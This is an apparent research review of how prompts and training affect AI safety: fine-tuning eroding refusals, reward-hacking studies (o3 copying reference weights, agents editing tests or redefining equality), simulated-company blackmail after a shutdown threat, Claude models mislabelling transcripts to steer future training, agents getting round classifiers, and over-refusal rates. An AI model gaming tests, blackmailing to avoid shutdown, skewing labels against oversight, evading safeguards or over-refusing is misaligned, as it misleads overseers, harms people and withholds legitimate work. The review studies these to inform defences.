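Even a redundant refusal instruction might be worth keeping if later training could weaken the refusals trained into the weights. Many businesses fine-tune chat models on their own data, which can make the models less safe even when the data are harmless. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests it complied with rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

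*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, by Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), tested whether a safety prompt could limit the loss of safety caused by fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5 chat models on harmless data, including school maths problems and medical conversations, varying the prompts used in training and testing. Models fine-tuned and tested with the same prompt lost much of their safety, even when it was a safety prompt. Fine-tuning without the safety prompt and adding it afterwards preserved safety much better, while keeping most of the improvement on the new task.

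A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to comply in the setting it sees during training. If every example includes the safety prompt and shows the model complying, the prompt becomes a cue to comply. If the examples omit the prompt, the model's earlier association between the prompt and refusal is more likely to survive. In that case, C rises in the four-cell table while D stays low, so a prompt that was redundant before fine-tuning becomes useful after it.

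This result is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that restoring a distilled prompt often lowers accuracy, because they were training the model to do without the prompt. Lyu and colleagues trained the model on an unrelated task and used the prompt to recover a behaviour that the new training had weakened. A bank that fine-tunes its assistant on customer enquiries is in a similar position to Lyu and colleagues. It should leave the safety lines out of the fine-tuning examples, put them back in the system prompt for deployment, and then repeat its tests with harmful and harmless messages.

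Reinforcement learning can also weaken refusals if the reward doesn't account for safety. *Safety Mid-Training* (October 2026) tested whether safety training between pretraining and post-training would last longer. Later reinforcement learning without safety rewards lowered one base model's safety score by 13.2 points, but lowered the score of the version with safety mid-training by only 1.4. Safety mid-training may therefore protect better than a prompt for a company that trains its own models, because it still works if someone leaves the prompt out. A business that rents a finished model cannot repeat the earlier stages, so a prompt may be its only option.

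The experiment does not show whether a safety prompt would have recovered the 13.2 points. Reinforcement learning that weakens refusals might also weaken obedience to the system prompt, so a developer cannot assume that a prompt tested on one version of a model will protect the next. Keeping the prompt makes most sense where over-refusal tests show that it causes few unnecessary refusals, as with Fable 5.1. GPT-5.2's additional 11 points of over-refusal would be a large increase to accept for a precaution.

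### Leaving the policy in the prompt

Rules that change often or differ between products are poorly suited to being trained into a model's weights. Anthropic's cybersecurity rules, for example, changed between two models released less than two months apart. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked requests to search source code for security flaws, which stopped some defensive work. The safeguards on Opus 5 allow these requests at every access level, but still block the same search in compiled programs, where it is more often a step towards an attack.

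Anthropic enforces these rules with classifiers, separate models that check conversations and can block them. Anthropic says that for Fable 5.1, a quick check of the model's internal activity screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a second, more capable classifier. The company trained its cyber classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, supplemented with attacks that automated testers generated. When the rules change, such a classifier generally needs new examples and more training.

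OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models released in October 2025, checks text against a written policy supplied by the developer. The model reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, and the developer can change the rules by editing the policy. A games forum could use the model to find posts about cheating, and a shopping site could use the same model to find fake reviews.

The prompt cannot become redundant here, because it supplies information that training cannot, such as what a particular forum will decide to ban next month. OpenAI trained the models to read and apply a policy, so better training makes the prompt more useful. When a chat model is instead trained to refuse a fixed list of harms, a prompt that repeats the list adds less.

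OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still be more accurate on complex risks, and that reasoning about a policy takes more time and computing power than running a small classifier. OpenAI's own systems save time and computing power by using small, fast classifiers to choose which content to send for the slower check. Written policies suit harms that are new or changing quickly, or for which there are few examples to train on.

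The bank could divide its rules in the same way. The refusal to help with fraud belongs in the weights, since it applies to every customer and should still apply when the system prompt is missing. The rule about which documents prove a customer's identity belongs in a written policy, because it may change with the law and the bank's staff need to read and correct it.

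## Do explicit prohibitions hold for agents trained by reinforcement learning?

Explicitly prohibiting misconduct usually reduces it in agents trained by reinforcement learning, but in published tests the reduction ranges from almost complete to none. Reinforcement learning may have rewarded the prohibited act, whereas a model told to refuse a request has usually already been rewarded for refusing during safety training.

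### How the conflict arises

A coding agent trained with RLVR gets a reward whenever its code passes the tests. Code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers gets the same reward as code that solves the problem, so an agent that finds this shortcut during training will tend to take it again. A developer who later writes "do not cheat" in the prompt is asking the agent to stop doing something that training rewarded.

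Whether a prohibition holds also depends on what the training prompts contained. If they never mentioned cheating, the prohibition is new to the model and may still work. If they forbade cheating and the scoring program failed to catch it, each rewarded cheat also taught the model to ignore the prohibition. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar effect in fine-tuning, where training with a safety prompt made that prompt less effective.

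*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models, where the second model in each pair was made from the first by further training, mainly reinforcement learning for reasoning. It counted how often each model took an unintended action that scored well, such as inventing a summary of an article whose file was empty, or logging an invalid sale to reach a quota. The second model did this more often in every pair, with relative increases of between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding tasks and 43% in the others, which fits the large share of maths and coding problems in the training. Part of the increase reflects greater ability, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat.

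### Telling o3 not to cheat

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated almost every time on one of its research engineering tasks. The agent had to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing the resulting weights much. It cheated by copying the finished reference weights instead of training the model. METR tried several changes to the prompt, but none reduced the cheating much.

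*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* describes an independent rerun with ten attempts per prompt. With the original prompt, o3 cheated in all ten. Adding a line that "you can't just copy the reference model" made no difference, and neither did a much longer rewrite that included the same ban. Adding "Any attempt on cheating will result in disqualification" reduced the cheating to three attempts. o3 went back to cheating when another version of the prompt presented the task as a casual request from a colleague.

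A gap of ten against three would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand, though this was the best of several prompts and a language model did the judging. The line that failed was the more specific one. It named the exact shortcut, so o3 could hardly have thought that copying was allowed. The line that worked threatened disqualification, so cheating would hurt the score. One of o3's visible remarks, "Real training is unnecessary for scoring", suggests that it was working for the score and took the threat as part of the scoring rules.

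*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* (2025) also found that small changes in wording changed models' behaviour a great deal. It tested Anthropic and OpenAI models in four scenarios, including one adapted from METR's benchmark and another from an experiment on whether models let themselves be shut down. The prompts ranged from "Please win at all costs" to "Please don't cheat".

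### Tasks that can be passed only by cheating

A high score on an ordinary coding test may come from cheating, and someone has to read the code to find out. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that contradict the task description. For example, a function might be described as returning 4 but tested for 5. In the "conflicting" version, the file contains both the correct test and the wrong one, so no honest program can pass. The share of tasks an agent passes is therefore its cheating rate. One set of tasks is based on short programming problems and another on bugs in real software projects.

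All four prompts tested on the short problems included the line "DO NOT MODIFY THE TESTS" in capitals. The loosest also asked the agent to pass all the tests. The second dropped that request. The third asked the agent to look for flawed tests and told it that a correct program mattered more than passing the tests. The strictest told the agent to stop and explain the flaw if it found a flawed test, rather than shape its code to pass. With either of the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time.

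The table shows how much the strictest wording helped. Its last column gives the factor by which the odds of cheating fell, which makes it fairer to compare models that started with different rates of cheating.

| Model and tasks | Cheating, looser prompt | Cheating, strict prompt | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% | about 1,000 |
| o3, short problems | over 85% | 33% | at least 11 |
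| GPT-5, software projects | 66% | 54% | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, software projects | 55% | 50% | 1.2 |

The same kind of prohibition nearly ended GPT-5's cheating on short problems but barely affected it on software projects. How well a prohibition holds therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so a developer who tests one on small examples cannot assume it will hold in a large codebase.

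One likely reason is that the software tasks made the instruction hard to obey. The prompt told the agent to stop when it found a flawed test, but the program running the experiment required a fixed number of turns and reported the failed tests after each submission. If an agent stopped and explained the problem, the program just reported that its code had failed. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. GPT-5 could evidently recognise most of the faulty tasks.

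Offering a way out reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found the same split. Permission to give up on an impossible task sharply reduced cheating in models from OpenAI and xAI, but either had no effect or slightly increased cheating in models from other companies. Two teams got this result independently, so it probably reflects how the companies train their models, although neither team could inspect that training.

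The models also cheated in different ways. On the software projects, more than 79% of cheating by the Claude models and by Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder consisted of editing the tests, which the prompt had forbidden. GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating over four methods: editing tests, writing code that recognised particular test cases, redefining "equals" so that every comparison returned true, and counting how often a function had run so that its answer could change accordingly. The last three methods don't violate a ban on modifying tests, but they defeat its purpose.

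This affects which technical barrier is worth adding. Making the test files read-only blocked the Claude models' main method of cheating, but not the others. Hiding the tests reduced cheating to almost nothing, but also worsened results on the original, solvable tasks.

### Newer models

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave each agent a prohibition written for its task, such as a ban on hard-coding test cases or on showing the customer rating link only to satisfied customers. Cheating fell in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which had a low rate to begin with. It fell almost to zero in the sales task but only slightly in the coding tasks, where reinforcement learning had raised it most. They point out that these prohibitions were unusually closely targeted. Developers rarely know every shortcut in advance, so prohibitions in ordinary use will probably reduce cheating less.

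Anthropic includes tests with and without an anti-hacking instruction in its system cards. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company gave models impossible coding problems and impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. These are the shares of tasks in which the models cheated:

| Model and test | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
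|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, coding | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Mythos Preview, coding | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Mythos Preview, computer use | 13.3% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview cheated less than Opus 4.6 without the instruction, and the instruction reduced its cheating more. So a prompt can still help after a model's unprompted behaviour improves, at least while cheating remains common. On computer use, Opus 4.6 cheated more with the instruction than without it, but a rise of that size could be chance unless Anthropic ran more than about 250 attempts per condition.

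Agents seldom face an impossible task in ordinary work, and they break rules far less often there. Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5 inside the company and found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, as in the coding tests, though most of the monitored outputs would have offered no reason to break a rule.

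OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 is more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* quotes two explanations from OpenAI: "overeagerness to complete the task" and reading the user's instructions "too permissively". If the second is right, explicit prohibitions should work well on GPT-5.6, since it mostly oversteps where no instruction forbids it. Overeagerness would be harder to fix with a prompt.

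### Blackmail in simulated companies

Reward hacking is a forbidden act that training plausibly rewarded. Blackmail is a useful comparison because no developer is known to have rewarded it. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in June 2025, models worked as agents in a fictional company. In one scenario, the agent learned from emails that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs.

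*From 8B to Frontier* reran the scenario on 22 models, with 100 runs per condition. One condition added an instruction not to jeopardise human safety. These were the blackmail rates:

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 95% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 85% |
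| DeepSeek Chat | 72% | 74% |

The same sentence prevented nearly nine tenths of the blackmail in one V4 model and about a third in the other, so results from one model don't reliably predict results from even a closely related one. The sentence had no effect on DeepSeek Chat, and we don't know whether it would have worked before that model's training.

The instruction's wording may explain some of this, because blackmail threatens a person's marriage and career more than their safety. V4 Pro's results partly support that explanation. In a scenario where the agent could let the executive die by cancelling an emergency call, the instruction cut the rate of cancelling from 91% to between 10% and 13%. But it also cut the rate of leaking confidential documents from 54% to 12%, although leaking has even less to do with human safety than blackmail does.

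Five newer models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) blackmailed in at most 1% of runs under every condition, including one that told them no human would review their actions. The safety instruction is therefore redundant for them in this scenario. However, these rates may be lower than they would be outside a test, because Sonnet 4.6 identified the situation as a test in its responses, and models may behave better when they detect one.

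### Reasons and demonstrations

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain how Anthropic trained the blackmail away. They considered faulty safety training and side effects of other training as possible causes, but settled on a gap in the safety training, which for the Claude 4 models had consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. When the model was put in charge of a company's email, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned in pretraining, much of it from science fiction, about how an AI behaves in such a story. In a related scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

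They also ran further reinforcement learning and found that behaviour kept improving, which they take as evidence against the other two explanations. But they trained only on tasks aimed at harmlessness, which leaves open whether rewards for finishing tasks, the kind that encourage reward hacking, had contributed.

The researchers tried to reduce Sonnet 4's misbehaviour on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) by training it on examples of good behaviour. They generated thousands of scenarios resembling the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong, and trained the model on them. Average misbehaviour across the three tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

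Next, the researchers added an instruction to the system prompt while generating the transcripts, then removed it before training, as in context distillation. The best version of the instruction described an assistant that thinks carefully about the role of AI agents, opposes deception and leaves final decisions to humans. The assistant behaved well in both sets of transcripts, but it was more likely to discuss its values and explain its choice in the set generated with the instruction. Training on that set reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data reduced it to about 1%.

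A third dataset did as well with one twenty-eighth of the text, although it looked nothing like the tests. In it, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. The most important step in making it was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%.

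Training on answers that gave reasons worked much better than training on demonstrations alone, though those answers may have been better in other ways too. Kutasov and colleagues recommend combining reasons with demonstrations. They also found that training on close copies of the tests can hide a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

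None of this is likely to stop reward hacking. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not keep a model from learning to cheat in training tasks that reward cheating. Those tasks need better scoring. Some developers have also tried permitting the cheating in the training prompt so that it does less damage to the rest of the model's behaviour.

### Why a prohibition fails

A model may break a rule because it did not take the rule into account, because it treated the rule as inapplicable, or because a trained tendency overrode it. The right remedy depends on which of these happened.

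There is little good evidence that models break explicit rules because they overlook them. If they did, making a rule more prominent should help, but Claude models edited tests despite a ban in capital letters, and repeating the ban on copying weights in a longer, clearer prompt had no effect on o3. More thinking should also reduce careless mistakes, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they compared cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low, although three of the differences were within the margin of error. Inattention may still matter in very long tasks, where the rule appeared thousands of words earlier.

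If the model had found a loophole, closing it should help. If it was instead following a stronger tendency, changing what the forbidden act achieves should change its behaviour, even if the rule stays the same. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that come close to testing both predictions, though on a different kind of rule-breaking. Models read transcripts in which Claude refused an operator's order on ethical grounds, for example an order to help run a surveillance system. Their only task was to label whether Claude had followed the operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant".

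In the standard version, the prompt added that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models out of such behaviour. Claude Mythos Preview then gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases. When the prompt attached that consequence to the "compliant" label instead, the figure fell to 16.7%. For Claude Opus 4.8, it fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts and the labelling rule were the same in both versions, so the difference arose because the models were choosing the label for its effect, not because they failed to read the rule.

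The models also used a loophole, sometimes reasoning that a refusal complied with Anthropic's guidelines and therefore counted as compliance. When Lynch and colleagues defined the labels to exclude that reading, Mythos Preview's wrong labels dropped to 6.7%, but in about three quarters of cases it gave no valid label, usually because it declined to. Opus 4.8 gave the correct label 92.2% of the time. The stricter definitions stopped most of the wrong labels in both models, but Mythos Preview still usually failed to label as instructed.

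The experiment also offered an option to decline alongside the looser definition. Most Claude models used it often, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label in 26.7% of cases and Opus 4.8 in 16.7%. Because the models were allowed to decline, those answers are hard to explain as anything but a preference about the outcome. The researchers had picked transcripts on subjects Claude tends to care about, so the rates are weak evidence of how reliable these models are as judges in general.

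The same reasoning suggests that models cheat in code for different reasons. GPT-5's tricks with comparison operators look like loophole-seeking, and the strict prompt's success on short problems supports this. o3's copying of the weights looks like a stronger tendency to cheat, because explicitly banning the copying failed but a penalty worked. Opus 4.1's editing of tests also fits a stronger tendency, since the ban left no obvious loophole. However, a way out that helped OpenAI's models did little for Opus 4.1. The missing experiment would separately vary how prominent the rule is, what it covers and whether the model has a way out, in one model before and after reinforcement learning.

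### What Anthropic advises

Anthropic still recommends a prohibition for coding agents that focus too much on passing tests. Its sample prompt requires a solution that works for all valid inputs and forbids hard-coded values and workarounds. It also includes a request to tell the user if a task is infeasible or a test is wrong. That request resembles the strictest ImpossibleBench prompt, and the results above suggest that it needs support from the software running the agent. If that software treats a report of a bad test as another failure, the agent has less reason to report one. For long projects, Anthropic suggests reminding Claude that removing or editing tests is unacceptable. Read-only test files would make that rule harder to break.

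Anthropic recommends instructing Claude never to send a payment itself, even when a person says they have approved it, and to prepare a request for someone else to release instead. Because this instruction only guides the model, Anthropic also advises giving an agent that must never pay a tool for queuing payments and no tool that can move money.

The text can also cause problems if it does not match the agent's tools. Suppose the bank's agent has a single payment tool, which holds every payment until an employee approves it. The prohibition bars the agent from using that tool, so the employee never sees the request and a legitimate payment does not go out. Anthropic solves this by adding a separate tool for requesting payments, or by deleting the two sentences about sending payments and relying on the employee's approval.

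## Does asking for explicit reasoning still make a model safer?

Telling a reasoning model to think step by step adds little, because it already does so. Whether thinking makes a model safer depends on what it thinks about. Working out how to answer a harmful question has made models more harmful, while training them to work through a safety policy before answering has made some of them safer without making them refuse more often.

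### Accuracy

The best measurements of the bare prompt's effect are of accuracy. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) at the Wharton business school tested eight models on 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each question 25 times in each of three ways: with "Think step by step", with an instruction to answer directly without explanation, and with no added instruction.

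For the five non-reasoning models, the step-by-step prompt beat the direct one by between 4.4% and 13.5% on average, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. Of the three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini improved by 2.9% and o4-mini by 3.1%, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 3.3% worse. The step-by-step prompt also made the reasoning models take 20–80% longer to respond, adding about 10–20 seconds per question.

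Even these gains overstate how much the prompt helps, because they are measured against an instruction that discourages reasoning. Without either instruction, many of the ordinary models wrote a short chain of thought.

Step-by-step prompting can also make a model less consistent, which average scores don't show. This matters because a safeguard has to work nearly every time. Meincke and colleagues measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly in all 25 attempts. With the step-by-step prompt, this share fell by 17.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 13.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

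OpenAI advises developers to leave "think step by step" out of prompts for its reasoning models, where the instruction is redundant. Telling a model not to think may not work either. Anthropic found that telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer directly did not stop it from thinking when its effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts in, was medium or higher.

### Step-by-step answers to harmful questions

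Early evidence suggested that asking for explicit reasoning made models less safe. Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, put 200 openly harmful questions to three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step". They labelled by hand whether each answer encouraged or discouraged the harmful behaviour.

Two of the versions come close to a before-and-after pair. According to Shaikh and colleagues, text-davinci-003 is the same underlying model as text-davinci-002 with improved reinforcement learning. These are the shares of answers that encouraged harm:

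| | Without the phrase | With the phrase | Increase in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 81% | 85% | 4 points |
| text-davinci-003 | 22% | 75% | 53 points |

The phrase barely affected the older model, which gave harmful answers to most of the questions with or without it. It made the newer model give many more harmful answers. Reinforcement learning had cut harmful answers by 59 points without the phrase, but by only 10 with it. A developer who had tested the phrase only on the older model would not have seen this effect.

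The position of the phrase "Let's think step by step" may explain this result. In the researchers' examples, it opens the model's own reply, where a refusal would otherwise start, so the reply begins as though the model meant to help. Refusals depend heavily on the first few tokens of an answer, as the distillation experiments described earlier also showed. In 13% of the harmful chains of thought that Shaikh and colleagues examined, the model mentioned that the behaviour was harmful, but it generally went on to help.

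They also tested for stereotypes, using questions that gave too little information to answer. One question mentioned a Mormon man and a Hindu man and asked which had more than one wife. Asked directly, the model correctly chose "not enough info". With the phrase added, it reasoned that Mormonism allows polygamy and chose the Mormon man. Across the three models and three sets of questions, the phrase reduced the share of unbiased answers by an average of 8.8 percentage points.

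Training had helped on this test, though. The phrase lowered text-davinci-002's score by 17.5 points on average but raised text-davinci-003's by about two. Adding an instruction to treat groups equally and choose "unknown" when information was missing left the newer model with almost no bias, whether or not it reasoned first. Shaikh and colleagues did not try a comparable instruction on the harmful questions, which were the newer model's main problem.

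The reasoning prompt that reduced bias in Ganguli and colleagues' experiments instructed the model to think about how to avoid bias. "Let's think step by step" doesn't specify what to think about, and a model given a harmful question will usually think about how to answer it.

### Deliberative alignment

Developers can choose the subject of the thinking by training it. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models to consult its written safety policies before answering. The procedure is a form of context distillation that includes the chain of thought:

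1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives this model safety-related requests, with the relevant policy text in the system prompt. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out poor examples, and OpenAI deletes the system prompt from the rest.
3. It fine-tunes the model on the requests, chains of thought and answers. Because the chains of thought discuss the policy, the model learns the policy's content as well as how to apply it.
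4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the second model scores the results against the policy.

The developer doesn't have to supply the policy when the model is in use, because the model recalls the relevant parts in its chain of thought. OpenAI contrasts this with RLHF and Constitutional AI, which use written rules only to produce training labels, so the model has to infer the rules from examples.

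In OpenAI's example, a user sends o1 a request in a simple letter-substitution cipher and tells it to reply without printing the decoded message. In its chain of thought, the model decodes the text into a question about taking payments the police can't trace. It identifies the cipher as a trick, applies the policy against helping people break the law, and refuses. The reasoning was necessary here because any model would have to decode the request before judging it.

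OpenAI reports that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while also refusing fewer of the harmless questions in XSTest. Improving on both measures is better evidence than giving fewer harmful answers alone, which a model could do by refusing more often. But o1 differs from those models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning the policy.

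Tests that leave out one stage at a time give a partial answer. The introduction to OpenAI's full paper, reprinted in the Chinese-language article *LLMs之o3*, reports that supervised training on the policy-based reasoning gave the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning then refined it. *Think-Reflect-Revise* (2025) tested a similar two-stage method on a model that handles images and text. Averaged over three jailbreak attacks, the original model answered safely 43.9% of the time. Supervised training alone raised this to 90.2%, and reinforcement learning alone to 81.6%. The two stages differed most on one attack, where reinforcement learning alone reached 59.5%, supervised training alone 90.5%, and both together 97.0%.

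This fits the earlier finding that reinforcement learning could not teach a model invented function names. Reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning that the model already produces sometimes, but a policy the model has never read has to be supplied another way.

The policy can also stay in the prompt. *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) has a model respond to a request by reasoning about two written specifications, one for behaviour and one for safety, and then revising its answer as a whole. Models did worst when they explicitly reasoned about neither specification, and leaving out any of the three steps lowered the score. A reasoning prompt can therefore still help when it includes rules to reason about.

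Reasoning from rules can fail because rules can be too blunt. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) gives the example of a teacher who wants students to attack a simple website that the class hosts itself. A model reasoning from a rule against all cyberattacks would refuse. The paper proposes having models reason from past cases as well as rules. OpenAI addressed the same problem by changing the reward. For GPT-5, it kept the two training stages but stopped scoring whether the model had correctly refused. It now penalises unsafe answers according to their severity and otherwise rewards helpfulness.

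Models trained this way can still behave unsafely, and *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes this to behaviour they retain from the base model.

### Switching the thinking off

Most open reasoning models learned to reason on maths and coding problems, without this kind of safety training. Some of them give harmful answers more often when they think first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, compared three small models made from DeepSeek's R1 with their chain of thought on and off. The models resisted jailbreaks well with it off and poorly with it on. The weights were the same in both conditions, so reasoning training had not removed the models' ability to refuse, but they used it less when they reasoned first.

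Switching the thinking off can also make a model refuse more harmless questions. *STAR-S* (2026) reports over-refusal for the largest of the same three models on two sets of harmless questions. The rate averaged 12.9% with normal thinking and 32.9% when the model had to skip its thinking. Adding a prompt instead left the average at 12.9%. Part of the model's apparent safety without a chain of thought therefore came from being more cautious about everything.

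Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, measured both sides of this trade-off in four open reasoning models. They sampled 32 answers to each request with thinking and 32 without, then compared the majority verdicts. The verdict stayed the same for 70–97% of requests, depending on the model and the type of request. Thinking made Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, and made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both, so no model improved on both types. GPT-OSS is OpenAI's own open model, so training on safety policies may explain why it was the exception.

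For these models, thinking acts much like the general push from a safety prompt described earlier, except that it can push in either direction. OpenAI's results for o1 suggest that the right training can get better results from thinking, though nobody has run Ri and colleagues' comparison of thinking turned on and off on o1.

### How early the model decides

Ri and colleagues also looked for when the decision to refuse forms. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity at the first token of its chain of thought, before it had written any visible reasoning. The classifier predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with 76–88% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The first word itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the internal activity, not the text. This information appeared when the model had nearly finished reading the request.

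They then cut chains of thought short and had the model answer from each fragment eight times. If q is the share of those eight answers that refuse, the measure of disagreement is:

4 · q · (1 − q)

This measure is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. After the first fifth of the chain of thought, the average was already below 0.2, equivalent to a split of about 95 to 5. The remaining four fifths rarely changed the outcome.

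These results are compatible with thinking playing a larger role than Ri and colleagues' summary suggests. The classifier is wrong for between one in eight and one in four outcomes, so it does not show that every decision is settled early. The first fifth of a long chain of thought may also contain real deliberation. And many requests are easy, so an early decision is often the right one. The comparison between thinking on and thinking off is stronger evidence, because thinking changed some verdicts but did not improve them overall. The models have at most about 20 billion weights, and much larger ones may behave differently.

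### Safety reminders inside the chain of thought

If the default thinking does not help, a developer might try to steer it. Ri and colleagues tested three methods that insert safety text into the chain of thought while the model is writing it. SafePath places a short safety statement at the start, PSR stops the model at intervals to reflect, and SafeRemind adds reminders at points where the model seems about to commit itself. These are the results for SafePath, in per cent:

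| Model | Harmful requests answered: without / with | Harmless requests refused: without / with | Odds of refusal multiplied by: harmful / harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 68.2 | 6.0 / 13.5 | 3.1 / 2.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 30.7 | 21.2 / 49.1 | 5.4 / 3.6 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 31.9 | 38.5 / 71.9 | 1.9 / 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 22.5 | 44.9 / 48.8 | 1.2 / 1.2 |

The last column shows how selective the added statement was. In most rows, it increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. If it had helped the model tell them apart, the first factor would be large and the second close to one. In Phi-4, it increased refusals of harmless requests by the larger factor, and the model ended up refusing nearly three quarters of them. Refusal rates are high even without the statement because Ri and colleagues chose difficult requests of both kinds, so fewer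 harmless requests would be refused in ordinary traffic.

The other two methods had similar results, though PSR had almost no effect on Qwen3-8B and made GPT-OSS slightly less safe. All three methods also tended to reduce back-and-forth in the chain of thought, so the safety text seems to have settled the model's decision more than it prompted deliberation. On average, a Phi-4 chain of thought switched between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance 0.66 times, compared with 0.12 times with SafePath.

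Those sentences came from outside the model and were inserted partway through its reasoning. A system prompt that asks the model to consider possible harm instead lets it write its own reasoning. As described earlier, such a prompt made GPT-4.1 much safer without increasing over-refusal, but it did increase over-refusal in GPT-5.2. GPT-4.1 is not a reasoning model and had more to gain.

### Training the decision to come first

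Chen and colleagues concluded from their on-and-off comparison that if the model judges requests more safely before it starts to reason, training should strengthen that first judgement. Their method, PreSafe, begins by recording which requests a safe model refuses. This can be the same reasoning model with its chain of thought switched off. They train a small classifier to predict those refusals, then use its predictions to label more requests.

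Next, they attach a temporary output to the reasoning model, which reads its internal activity before the chain of thought begins and estimates the probability that the request deserves a refusal. Training pushes this estimate towards the classifier's, and the correction passes back into the model's weights. At the same time, ordinary supervised training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests at once and to reason normally about the others. The full loss is:

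loss = supervised fine-tuning loss + λ · error in the early safety estimate

where λ sets the weight of the second part. Chen and colleagues remove the temporary output after training, so the finished model runs as before.

They compared PreSafe with SafeChain, which fine-tunes a model on examples of safe reasoning, and R2D, which trains it to assess safety as it reasons. The table shows the percentage of 313 harmful requests that two of their six models answered, and the percentage of 500 ordinary requests that they refused:

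| Safety training | R1-distilled 7B: harmful answered / ordinary refused | Qwen3-8B: harmful answered / ordinary refused |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 66.0 / 4.0 | 26.4 / 11.8 |
| SafeChain | 45.2 / 9.6 | 40.7 / 11.0 |
| R2D | 16.3 / 38.2 | 1.5 / 71.8 |
| PreSafe | 5.4 / 11.4 | 4.5 / 10.8 |

SafeChain made Qwen3-8B less safe, perhaps because fine-tuning disturbed the model's existing safety training. (Another table in the paper gives SafeChain's rates of harmful answers as its refusal rates, which looks like a copying error.) R2D nearly eliminated harmful answers from Qwen3-8B but made it refuse most ordinary requests.

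R2D also lowered scores on maths and science tests, a drop that researchers call the safety tax, while PreSafe and SafeChain left them about the same. PreSafe has the best balance here, but it still refuses about one ordinary request in ten, which would be unacceptable in most products. Some of those refusals may be scoring errors, since even the original models were scored as refusing between 4% and 17% of ordinary requests.

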